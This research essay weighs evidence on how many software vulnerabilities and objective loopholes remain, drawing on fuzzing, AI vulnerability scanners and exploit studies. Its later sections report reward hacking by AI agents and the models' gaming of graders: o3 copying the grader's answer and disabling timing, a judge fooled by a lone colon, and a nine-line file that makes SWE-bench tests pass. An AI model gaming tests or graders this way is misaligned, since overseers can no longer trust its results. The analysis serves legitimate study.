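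One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. It had probably been there for two decades, and Google thinks the existing human-written targets could not have exposed it. The new targets also reached over 370,000 lines of code, across 272 projects, that the old ones had never run. In the most extreme case, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

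The explanation must be different for cJSON, a small library for reading JSON, because the AI-written target exposed a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written target. Google explains that running every line of a function doesn't test every path through it or every state it can be in, and that different settings can change its behaviour.

So some of the faults that fuzzing has left behind don't need a cleverer search. A search that takes little compute could find these 26 once it was given a starting point chosen with an understanding of the code. Google's example also weakens any estimate of p taken from a clean campaign, because a fault's failure rate is exactly zero if the fuzz target never switches on the setting that the fault needs.

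### A fuzzer and a language model on the same engine

The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed to test JavaScript engines by generating JavaScript programs. BigSleep, which is built on a language model, reviews new code changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli usually starts testing the same changes within a few hours.

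Between April and September 2026, which tool came out ahead depended on what one counted.

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without marked duplicates | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's total included many configuration problems with little effect on security, and Fuzzilli's 178 included many duplicates and reports that needed no action. The last row gives the fairest comparison, and Groß calls the result roughly a tie. He doesn't compare the cost per bug, because Google hasn't tuned either tool to reduce that cost.

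The tools often found different vulnerabilities. The overlap in the bugs they reported was 25%, although Groß warns that comparing reported bugs tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug soon after one tool reports it, before the other tool finds it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, he estimated that the overlap in what the tools could find was roughly 60%.

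Overlap between two searches can give an estimate of what both have missed. This is the fish-counting method from ecology, usually called capture–recapture. Suppose Fuzzilli finds n₁ vulnerabilities, BigSleep finds n₂, and m of them are the same. If the searches are independent, BigSleep should find the same share of Fuzzilli's vulnerabilities as of all the vulnerabilities there are. So m/n₁ is about equal to n₂/N, where N is the unknown total, and

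N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

A 25% overlap could mean a quarter of Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities or a quarter of all the distinct ones, and the two readings give different values of m. The table includes both readings for 25% and for 60%. The 60% rows are only illustrative, because that figure comes from a different set of vulnerabilities.

| Overlap | Found by both (m) | Distinct vulnerabilities found | Estimated total (N) | Estimated number missed |
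|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of Fuzzilli's | 9 | 73 | 185 | 112 |
| 25% of all distinct | 16 | 66 | 104 | 38 |
| 60% of Fuzzilli's | 22 | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| 60% of all distinct | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |

The estimated number missed runs from 3 to 112, which is too wide to be much use. The estimate also assumes that the two tools find vulnerabilities independently, which is almost certainly false because some vulnerabilities are easy for any tool to find. Suppose there are 200 vulnerabilities, and each tool has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 4% chance of finding each of the other 150. Each tool would find about 46, and about 32 of those would be the same. The formula would then give a total of 46 × 46 / 32 ≈ 66, about a third of the true number.

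Dependence can also push the estimate up. If a fuzzer and a language model are good at finding different kinds of fault, they will share few finds even if together they have found nearly everything. Groß's results suggest that the tools have different strengths, and fixing faults promptly reduces the measured overlap further. Nobody knows which bias is larger here. The comparison is better evidence for his own conclusion that a substantial share of these vulnerabilities can be found by only one of the two methods, including some that only fuzzing finds.

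Language models also differ from one another in the flaws they find. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the security company Echo ran three models on the same versions of three widely used projects. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one.

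If each model had the same independent chance p of finding any issue, the ratio of issues found once to issues found twice would be (1 − p)/p. Here it is 100/20 = 5, so p is 1/6. Three models would then miss (5/6)³, or 58%, of the issues, which puts the total at about 287. Under the same assumption, all three would agree on about 1.3 issues, and they agreed on one, though this match doesn't prove much. If some issues are harder to find than others, the true total is probably higher. But any false alarms that got through Echo's checks would inflate the estimate, because a single model would have raised most of them.

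### Searching the same code again

A more straightforward way to see whether faults are running out is to fix everything one search has found and then search again. This happened more or less by accident with radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs. It has over a million lines of code, and one person maintains it as a hobby. The maintainer, who writes as pancake, had used fuzzing, memory checkers and static analysis on it for years (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). Early in 2026 he got access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI, and fixed all the bugs it found.

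In October he applied to have Anthropic's scanner examine the same project. Two weeks later he received 372 reports, each with an input that reproduced the fault, so he could test every one. He spotted no false positives. He fixed about 200 of the faults in four days. When he and his AI tools looked for similar mistakes near a reported one, they sometimes found four more, and the list grew to roughly 1,500 findings. The 372 reports are a more reliable count because the larger figure includes duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign.

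A later OpenAI search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also found far more than an earlier one. In June, The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 working exploits from Daybreak that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take it over. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported 948 vulnerabilities of this type from a single run, which used $1.2 million of model time. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the system identified 1,724 flaws in all, or about $700 per flaw. These figures exclude the cost of the human researchers who reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them.

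OpenAI had a new model and may also have searched much harder the second time, so the rise from 24 to 948 doesn't measure a change in the kernel. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, notes that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. The kernel also changes quickly, so some of the flaws may be too recent for fuzzers to have had much chance of finding them. Even allowing generously for all this, hundreds of serious faults had survived in one of the most closely examined programs in the world.

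The findings Carlini and colleagues described also leave out most logic bugs, since the team concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically.

### Whether faults are sparse or dense

Security researchers were debating how many vulnerabilities remained in software long before language models could read code. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that the available data showed no clear improvement in software despite the effort to find and patch holes. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence of slow progress in OpenBSD. People were reporting fewer vulnerabilities in its oldest code over time, although the median lifetime of those vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. The TCP fault was in OpenBSD for most of the period they studied and remained there for two decades after their study.

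Other researchers measured rediscovery, which is how often two people independently find the same vulnerability. Frequent rediscovery suggests that there are few to find, by the same reasoning as capture–recapture. In 2017 the RAND Corporation examined a private stockpile of secret vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of them within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15% to 20%, using public records for software such as browsers and Android. The faults in the stockpile were probably harder to find, because its owners had a reason to keep those that others were unlikely to discover. Both figures are low enough to suggest that many vulnerabilities remained. Both also have the same weakness as the V8 estimate, since researchers tend to look in the same places.

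Spring quotes Dan Geer, a security analyst who thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a government to corner the market by buying them up. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones would still help a lot. Spring goes further and argues that there are always more vulnerabilities to find in any modern software. He bases this on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether every possible program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being free of vulnerabilities.

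The theorem rules out any single method that works on all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as they have for CompCert and the 123 libraries. The theorem also doesn't determine how many faults a given program has. A program may fail on infinitely many inputs because of one missing check, and a programmer can fix all of those failures by adding it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took nearly the opposite view in 2026, arguing that defects are finite and that developers can now hope to find them all. Its record gives some grounds for optimism. According to pancake, Firefox 150 shipped in April with fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos had found, after about two months of work by more than 100 developers. But by November, Slashdot reports, OpenAI's new model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox.

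Those 81 flaws don't refute Mozilla's claim. Any given version of Firefox has a finite amount of code and so a finite number of mistakes, and the counts came from different models at different times. The practical questions are whether developers remove faults faster than they add them and whether each new model exposes faults that the last one could not find. So far, newer models have kept exposing them. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, and radare2 had 372 left after its maintainer had fixed everything from an earlier search. Mozilla may eventually be right about well-funded projects like Firefox, but a single volunteer with 1,500 findings will have a much harder time getting to the end of the list.

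### Three answers to whether these faults are rare

Very few inputs trigger the faults that fuzzing left behind. Almost no video files have 65,536 slices in one frame, and almost no network traffic contains an acknowledgement that starts two billion bytes from where it should. There are many such faults, as the Linux and radare2 findings show. How hard they are to find depends on the search method. Many years of fuzzing missed them, but a model that could read the code found the OpenBSD fault in a thousand runs.

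This gives some support to the bounded-search objection. The argument from fuzzing relies on search that takes little compute, and such search has missed many edge cases. But the objection also holds only if np stays small, and p depends on the search method as much as on the fault. The model's one success in a thousand runs suggests a p of roughly one in a thousand, on a fault that random packets would almost never trigger. A thousand is a very small n for a fuzzer, which can make that many attempts in a second. So if an AI agent can read the rules, an estimate of p from random draws can't show that the agent will miss a loophole.

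## From crash to exploit, and from patch to the next exploit

A fault that is easy to find may still be of little use to whoever finds it. Most faults that fuzzers report only crash the program. An exploit is an input that uses a fault to produce an effect the attacker has chosen, such as reading a secret or taking over the machine. A crash is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a service, as the OpenBSD fault would have allowed. For almost any other purpose, the program has to keep running after the fault occurs, and the attacker has to control what it does.

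### Steering a broken program

Security researchers describe this steering as programming a "weird machine". According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term comes from a 2009 talk. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) explains that a program with faults may contain a second, accidental computer. Its instructions are pieces of the program's own code, each of which does something small and predictable when it receives the right data. An exploit is a program that the attacker writes for this accidental computer in the form of inputs.

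Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formalizes this idea. It starts with the machine the developer meant to build, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. The real program imitates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold vastly more configurations than the imitation needs. A configuration is sane if it matches a state of the intended machine, and transitory if the program is partway between two such states. Every other configuration is a weird state, and a vulnerability is a way of getting into one. Once in a weird state, the program keeps applying its normal rules to data they were never meant for, and each further input moves it to another state. The attacker succeeds if some sequence of inputs breaks a security property, a rule the intended machine always obeys.

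Very few input sequences give an attacker control of a program after a fault. Dullien (2011) noted in the slides for *Exploitation and state machines* that most moves from a weird state lead straight to a crash. Suppose an attack takes five inputs after the fault, and at each step one input in 100 moves the program in a useful direction. A blind search would get all five right once in 10 billion attempts, even if it triggered the fault every time. Coverage feedback would probably not help much, because it rewards inputs for running new code and not for gaining control.

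Whether a fault is useful to an attacker also depends on how the programmer built the software. Dullien's 2017 paper gives the example of a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one only to someone who sends its password. He wrote two versions and imagined an attacker who could pause either one at any moment and flip a single bit of its stored data. One version keeps its data in linked lists, where each entry records the location of the next, and a single flipped bit lets the attacker obtain someone else's secret. The other uses a plain table. Dullien proved that an attacker could achieve anything a flipped bit allows in this version by sending at most 10,000 extra messages instead. That many guesses at a 32-bit password have about a two-in-a-million chance of success, so the flipped bit is of little use.

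That proof covers a tiny program, but Dullien expects most memory errors in large programs to be exploitable by someone with enough time to prepare. He lists several that experts wrongly dismissed as harmless. Carlini and colleagues nearly made the same mistake with a 17-year-old fault in the operating system FreeBSD. From the source code, they might have concluded that a standard defence made it unexploitable. But when their model tried to exploit it anyway, none of the usual defences turned out to apply to that part of the code. A judgement that a fault is harmless is therefore weaker evidence than a working exploit, which proves that the fault is exploitable.

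### How many malfunctions are useful

Carlini and colleagues ran a test on about 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points that gives a measured ratio of crashes to takeovers. The test also covered two older Anthropic models. The first row below adds the two mildest grades, assuming the published counts for the older models don't overlap.

| Worst result at an entry point | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
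|---|---|---|
| Crash in the two mildest grades | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Crash in the next two grades | 1 | A handful |
| Full control of what the program runs next | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview achieved about one takeover for every 60 mild crashes. At that rate, each older model would have achieved about four takeovers, with a 1% to 2% chance of achieving none. The older models therefore seem to have been worse at exploiting faults as well as finding them.

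An experiment on the Firefox browser separates the two skills more cleanly, because both models worked from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases. These are counts of successful attempts, not distinct flaws, and the exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the whole browser with all its defences. Even so, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

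Mythos Preview also exploited flaws that other people had found. The team gave it a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel, and it picked out 40 as potentially exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those 40 produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence.

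The proportion of useful faults can be much lower in software that people have already examined closely, such as curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. On 5 November 2026, curl's maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects with AI. Anthropic had rated one report as medium severity and the other 44 as low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened when the maintainers checked them.

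| The maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| "Just a bug" | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 correctly identified a malfunction and five correctly identified a vulnerability, none above low severity. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He adds that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, and that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was low partly because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as one. They also judged the reports without trying to build exploits, so they may have underestimated a few.

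Figures for software in general are rather different. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined public records of vulnerabilities and attacks. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the main comparison. Remote code execution (RCE) lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network.

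| | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Rated low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Rated medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Rated higher (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws were more serious on average because more of them were rated medium risk rather than low. The share rated above medium was about the same in both groups. Google thinks the pattern is largely due to researchers often pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure. The public records also omit many AI-found flaws. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws, and curl's experience suggests that the results depend heavily on the target.

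Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google saw attacks on only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. This ratio is a poor measure of how many were exploitable, since attackers need only a few good ones, some attacks go unnoticed, and the newest flaws had been public for only a few weeks. The trend is more informative. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a public patch, and Google thinks attackers may be using AI to work backwards from the patch to an exploit.

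Finding a malfunction already took little effort at the time of the first Wisconsin study, but turning one into something useful took a skilled person until very recently. In 2026, models began to do much of that work. This difference matters to the argument from fuzzing because a loophole has to raise an AI's score, which makes it more like an exploit than a crash. The number of crashes therefore overstates how often a blind search would find a useful loophole. If one malfunction in 60 were useful, a blind search would need, on average, about 60 times as many tries to find a useful one as to find any malfunction.

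That adjustment may be too harsh. An attacker usually wants a particular effect and has to get past defences built to prevent it. A loophole only has to score higher than the honest options, which could be much easier.

### When harmless failures add up

When someone dismisses a fault as harmless, security researchers typically reply that an attacker may be able to combine it with others. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone then registered the domain and began to receive the replies, which had seemed certain to vanish, along with returned messages. Some of these emails contained bank statements.

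Attackers can also combine memory errors. Linux puts its code and data at random locations, so an attacker with a flaw that allows writing to memory doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that only reveals a location is also little use alone, but the two together can be enough to take over the machine. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws into a working exploit.

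An exploit may not even need a faulty component. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) studies platforms that pass data between AI models and other tools. It describes pairs of processing stages that each work correctly but create a weird machine when one feeds the other. The dangerous inputs pass through the first stage intact, and the second stage then treats them as instructions. Testing each stage separately would not reveal the problem.

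The number of bug combinations grows quickly. The 36 reports that curl's maintainers called "just a bug" form 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three. Nearly all of these are surely useless, but no one can check them all by hand.

Still, this reply supports the case for skilled attackers more than the case for blind search. If each of two faults has a failure rate of one in a million and an attack needs both in the same input, a blind fuzzer hits the combination about once in 10¹² tries. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 32 years. The search becomes practical only if the fuzzer can detect and keep an input that triggers the first fault, and a fuzzer built to look for crashes isn't designed to recognize a fault that only reveals a memory location. An attacker who understands what each fault provides can combine them deliberately.

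One way to guard against combinations is to fix every failure. OpenBSD has a reputation for treating any crash as a security flaw, however unlikely the trigger. Its patch list, however, labels some fixes "SECURITY FIX" and others "RELIABILITY FIX", and heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* shows that the patch for the 27-year-old TCP fault was labelled "RELIABILITY FIX". The developers still fixed the fault promptly, with three lines of code, about two weeks before Anthropic announced it, so the policy seems to be more about fixing every crash than about labelling each one a security flaw.

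Treating every bug as an emergency also leaves maintainers less time for the few that matter, and this gets worse as searches improve. Two weeks after the scanner's report arrived, curl's maintainers had still not dealt with 11 of the bugs, and nobody had yet analysed 23 more that Anthropic had reported as ordinary bugs.

### Attackers who come back after a patch

Software also offers a test of the nearest unblocked strategy, the pattern in which banning one bad solution leads to a close variant. A patch bans one route of attack, so if the pattern holds for attackers, many new attacks should use flaws similar to those developers have already patched. Software security mostly meets Arbital's conditions for the pattern, because attackers will accept any route to the same result and a large program has too many routes for anyone to list.

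Google's Project Zero tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the developer has a fix. By 15 June 2022, Stone (2022) had counted 18 for the year. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four of those nine were variants of flaws attackers had used in 2021. In another post that month, Stone (2022) put the share of variants at 25% for 2020. For all of 2022, it was 17 out of 41, or 41%, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

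In two of the 2022 cases, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, developers had blocked the known exploit's route but left the underlying mistake in place, and attackers reached it by another route. In an iPhone case, the patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. These patches closely resemble the failed patch in Yudkowsky's cauldron story. Beer (2022), also at Project Zero, explains the pattern by saying that "attackers will take the path of least resistance".

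Two of the nine cases on Stone's list don't fit. They were old flaws that came back because a later change undid the patch, so attackers didn't have to find a new route. One of them, in Apple's Safari browser, was fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. That leaves seven cases out of 18 in which attackers used a flaw close to a patched one but not covered by the patch.

Seven out of 18 is still a lot if vulnerabilities are as plentiful as the searches of Linux and radare2 suggest, because an attacker who picked hidden flaws at random would seldom pick one similar to a known one. But the similarity could have other causes. Programmers repeat their mistakes, so similar flaws occur whether or not anyone patches them. Defenders may also be better at spotting attacks that resemble earlier ones, which would inflate the share of variants among the attacks they detect. And more than half of the zero-days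 in 2022 were not variants, so after a patch, attackers often turned to a different kind of flaw.

The attackers were also skilled people who could study the patch. A blind fuzzer doesn't use information about past fixes, so it doesn't focus its tests near them. A fuzzer that randomly changes the input from a published crash would stay close to the old flaw, and could plausibly find some variants without analyzing the code. Stone's counts don't show how many of the 2022 variants such a fuzzer could have found.

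A commenter on Arbital's article objects that the pattern may not matter much for AI, because nobody sensible would build an advanced system by choosing a goal and then adding a penalty for each bad result. The commenter thinks such a design looks "totally doomed" from the start, so people will look for a different one. Stone's account gives some reason to doubt this, because the companies behind Windows, Chromium and the iPhone employ excellent engineers and still shipped patches that covered only the example in front of them. Stone's explanation is that a complete fix takes investment and planning, and companies also want to protect their users quickly. AI developers who find a loophole shortly before a release will be under similar pressure.

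### Removing the root cause

A patch can fail by blocking an attack without fixing the underlying mistake. Dullien similarly criticises defences that stop only one method of exploitation. He compares them to banning a single idiom in a programming language, because the attacker can usually get the same result another way. He prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program immediately, whatever the attacker planned to do next.

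Some repairs have removed a whole class of faults. By 2020, for example, Miller's group no longer found crashes caused by gets(). Memory-safe languages such as Rust go further by preventing a program from reading or writing outside the space reserved for it. The group's tests didn't crash any Rust utilities, although the sample was small. A few utilities hung, because memory safety doesn't stop a program from getting stuck in a loop.

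Attackers also seem to succeed less when browsers make exploitation harder in general. Security Affairs reports that the number of zero-days detected in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, and cites browsers' efforts to prevent exploitation as one of the main reasons. This is weaker evidence than the Rust result. The total for all software also fell, from 69 to 41, and The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* quotes Stone's warning that the drop was not a clear-cut win for security.

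Preventing one class of vulnerability does not prevent the others. The Java vulnerabilities in the Gondar study were serious even though Java prevents most memory errors. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent every memory error. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps customers' systems apart on a shared computer, that was written in a memory-safe language. The error was in a section that has to handle raw memory directly to control the hardware. The model could not turn it into a working exploit.

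Memory safety works as a general repair because people can state the rule in one sentence and a computer can enforce it without knowing what the program is for. A similar rule for AI objectives would have to pick out loopholes without a full description of what people want, and it's hard to see what that rule could be. Arbital suggests letting an AI use only strategies that people have approved, instead of banning the bad ones. Such an agent would have far fewer neighbouring strategies to switch to, but it also couldn't use any good plan that nobody had thought to approve.

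## Loopholes that cheap search has found in AI training and evaluation

Two premises of the argument from fuzzing need evidence from AI systems. Premise 2 is that an AI agent's options contain edge cases, as a complex program's inputs do. Premise 3 is that the agent's search is at least as strong as cheap search. Much of this evidence comes from training, in which a computer makes many attempts at a task and an automatic score determines which attempts influence later ones.

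### Training as a search guided by a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a task repeatedly, and the training program adjusts it to behave more like it did in its high-scoring attempts. An evolutionary algorithm gets a similar effect by copying the best-scoring candidates with random changes. Both resemble a coverage-guided fuzzer, because the search advances by building on the few attempts that make progress.

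A fuzzer keeps inputs that make the program do something new, while training keeps behaviour that scores well. Training can therefore approach a loophole step by step only if the score rises along the way. A fuzzer also has a separate oracle that reports a crash as a failure. In training, the score both guides the search and defines success, so a loophole is scored as an excellent solution and the agent uses it more and more.

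Suppose an agent finds a loophole in one attempt out of 10,000. In its first 100,000 attempts, it would find the loophole about ten times. If each round of training after that doubled the odds of using it, the agent would use it in most attempts after 14 rounds. How often an agent uses a loophole before training is therefore a poor guide to how often it will use it afterwards.

### A bug in Q*bert

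Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a very simple method from the 1970s, called an evolution strategy, to train neural networks on eight Atari games. Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers and chose its moves from the pixels on the screen. Training repeated three steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add random noise to each.
2. Let each copy play one game.
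3. Replace the current network with a weighted average of the 50 best-scoring copies.

One network trained to play Q*bert, a game in which the player hops between platforms, finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. The platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the previous best score was around 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

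Each training run used the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors and completed at most a few thousand rounds. At 798 games a round, 1,000 rounds is about 800,000 games and 5,000 rounds is about 4 million. A fuzzer making 1,000 runs a second would reach 4 million runs in a little over an hour, although a game of Q*bert takes far more computation than a typical fuzzing run.

The bug was still fairly hard to trigger. Of the three Q*bert runs in the main results, only one had an average score high enough to reflect the bug, and none had such a score a fifth of the way through training. The successful network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed only in how they began. Another network found an easier trick. It jumped off the platform to lure an enemy after it, and the points for the kill earned back the lost life, so the network could repeat the trick indefinitely.

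In other games, the same search got stuck in ordinary, rather poor play. In most runs of Seaquest, a submarine game, it settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This fits the bounded-search objection, so the experiment has examples for both sides.

### An empty list and a perfect landing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes similar cases outside games. GenProg, a tool that repairs software by evolving changes to it, received a faulty sorting program and a set of tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

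In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it found solutions with nearly perfect scores almost immediately. They braked so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which scored as a very gentle landing. AFL++ found the same kind of mistake in Lean's runtime, where a sum wrapped round to 23. Feldt's experiment also led to early work on using evolutionary search to test software.

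The collection doesn't give the number of tries in either case, but both loopholes were probably easy to find. A program that returns nothing is simpler than one that sorts, and a controller can brake too hard without any skill.

### What happens when the agent becomes more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how an agent's abilities affect its exploitation of flawed scores. They wrote nine flawed scores for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing an Atari game. They paired each flawed score with a "true" score representing what the designers wanted. They then trained agents whose number of adjustable parameters varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

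In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the score measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car was stuck.

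More capable agents did worse on the true score in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. Checking the scores beforehand might not have exposed the flaws, because most of the flawed scores tended to rise and fall with the true ones.

These results partly support the bounded-search objection, since the smaller agents often did reasonably well without exploiting the flaws. But someone who watched only those agents would have had little warning of what the larger ones would do. Pan and colleagues designed all nine scores to be flawed, so five out of nine is not a rate for real objectives. Some of the five cases are also debatable. The larger insulin agents, for example, counted as misaligned because their treatment cost more, even though they reduced the patient's health risk.

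### Graders that accept wrong answers

In much of today's training and testing, a program or AI model called a grader checks the agent's work and assigns the score. A grader is a kind of oracle, and it can have loopholes of its own.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used a method close to fuzzing to check programs written by language models. Their tool, EvalPlus, generated about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. It had a language model write inputs, mutated them to produce more, and compared each program's output with a correct solution's. The new tests exposed many wrong programs that had passed the old ones, and some models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

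AI models that judge written answers can be even easier to fool. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, designed an irrelevant answer to confuse the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic ranking of chatbots, and used random search to improve its wording. When they submitted this answer to every question, the judge preferred it to a strong model's answers 86.5% of the time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that some judges marked a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:", as a correct solution to a problem. They noticed the fault when an agent in training began to produce such openings and little else. Training a new judge on examples of these empty answers largely fixed the fault.

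An agent that can run commands has more ways to interfere with its grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI auditor that reads a benchmark's code, lists the flaws, and writes an exploit to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an audit by the team a month earlier got 100% on six of the eight.

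SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects, has one of the simplest loopholes. The grader runs its tests in a container with the agent's submitted files. It first restores the official test files but does not remove files the agent added. An agent can therefore add a nine-line file that the testing program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass.

BenchJack's success is good evidence for premise 2, because it means that ordinary, widely used objectives contain loopholes that cover nearly every task. It is not evidence about blind search, because BenchJack reads the code. An agent taking the test may also be able to find some of these loopholes. Wang and colleagues mention a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the fix from the project's history. Its reported score was 81.4%.

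### Which benchmarks the patches fixed

Wang and colleagues then had another AI agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, only four patches had reduced its success by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design, since blocking one exploit leaves many others if the agent being tested can change the environment in which the grader runs.

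The four better-designed benchmarks went through up to three rounds of patching and searching. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that BenchJack eventually found no more variants on those two benchmarks, though a stronger auditor might.

One of the other two was SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because Verified could reject correct solutions. The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, disputed that recommendation. Before the patches, BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly every task in both.

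### How often current agents cheat

The Q*bert bug and the empty list are anecdotes. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the editors asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing strange happened, so the stories are evidence that simple searches can find loopholes, but not of how often they do. More recent studies of AI agents do count their runs.

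METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some of the first counts of how often models cheat on tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code instead searched the running program for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing.

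One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. METR also suggests that those tasks may have been harder. When METR asked o3 ten times whether that plan matched what the user intended, it answered "no" every time.

A more recent study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, describes these as tasks requiring at least eight hours.

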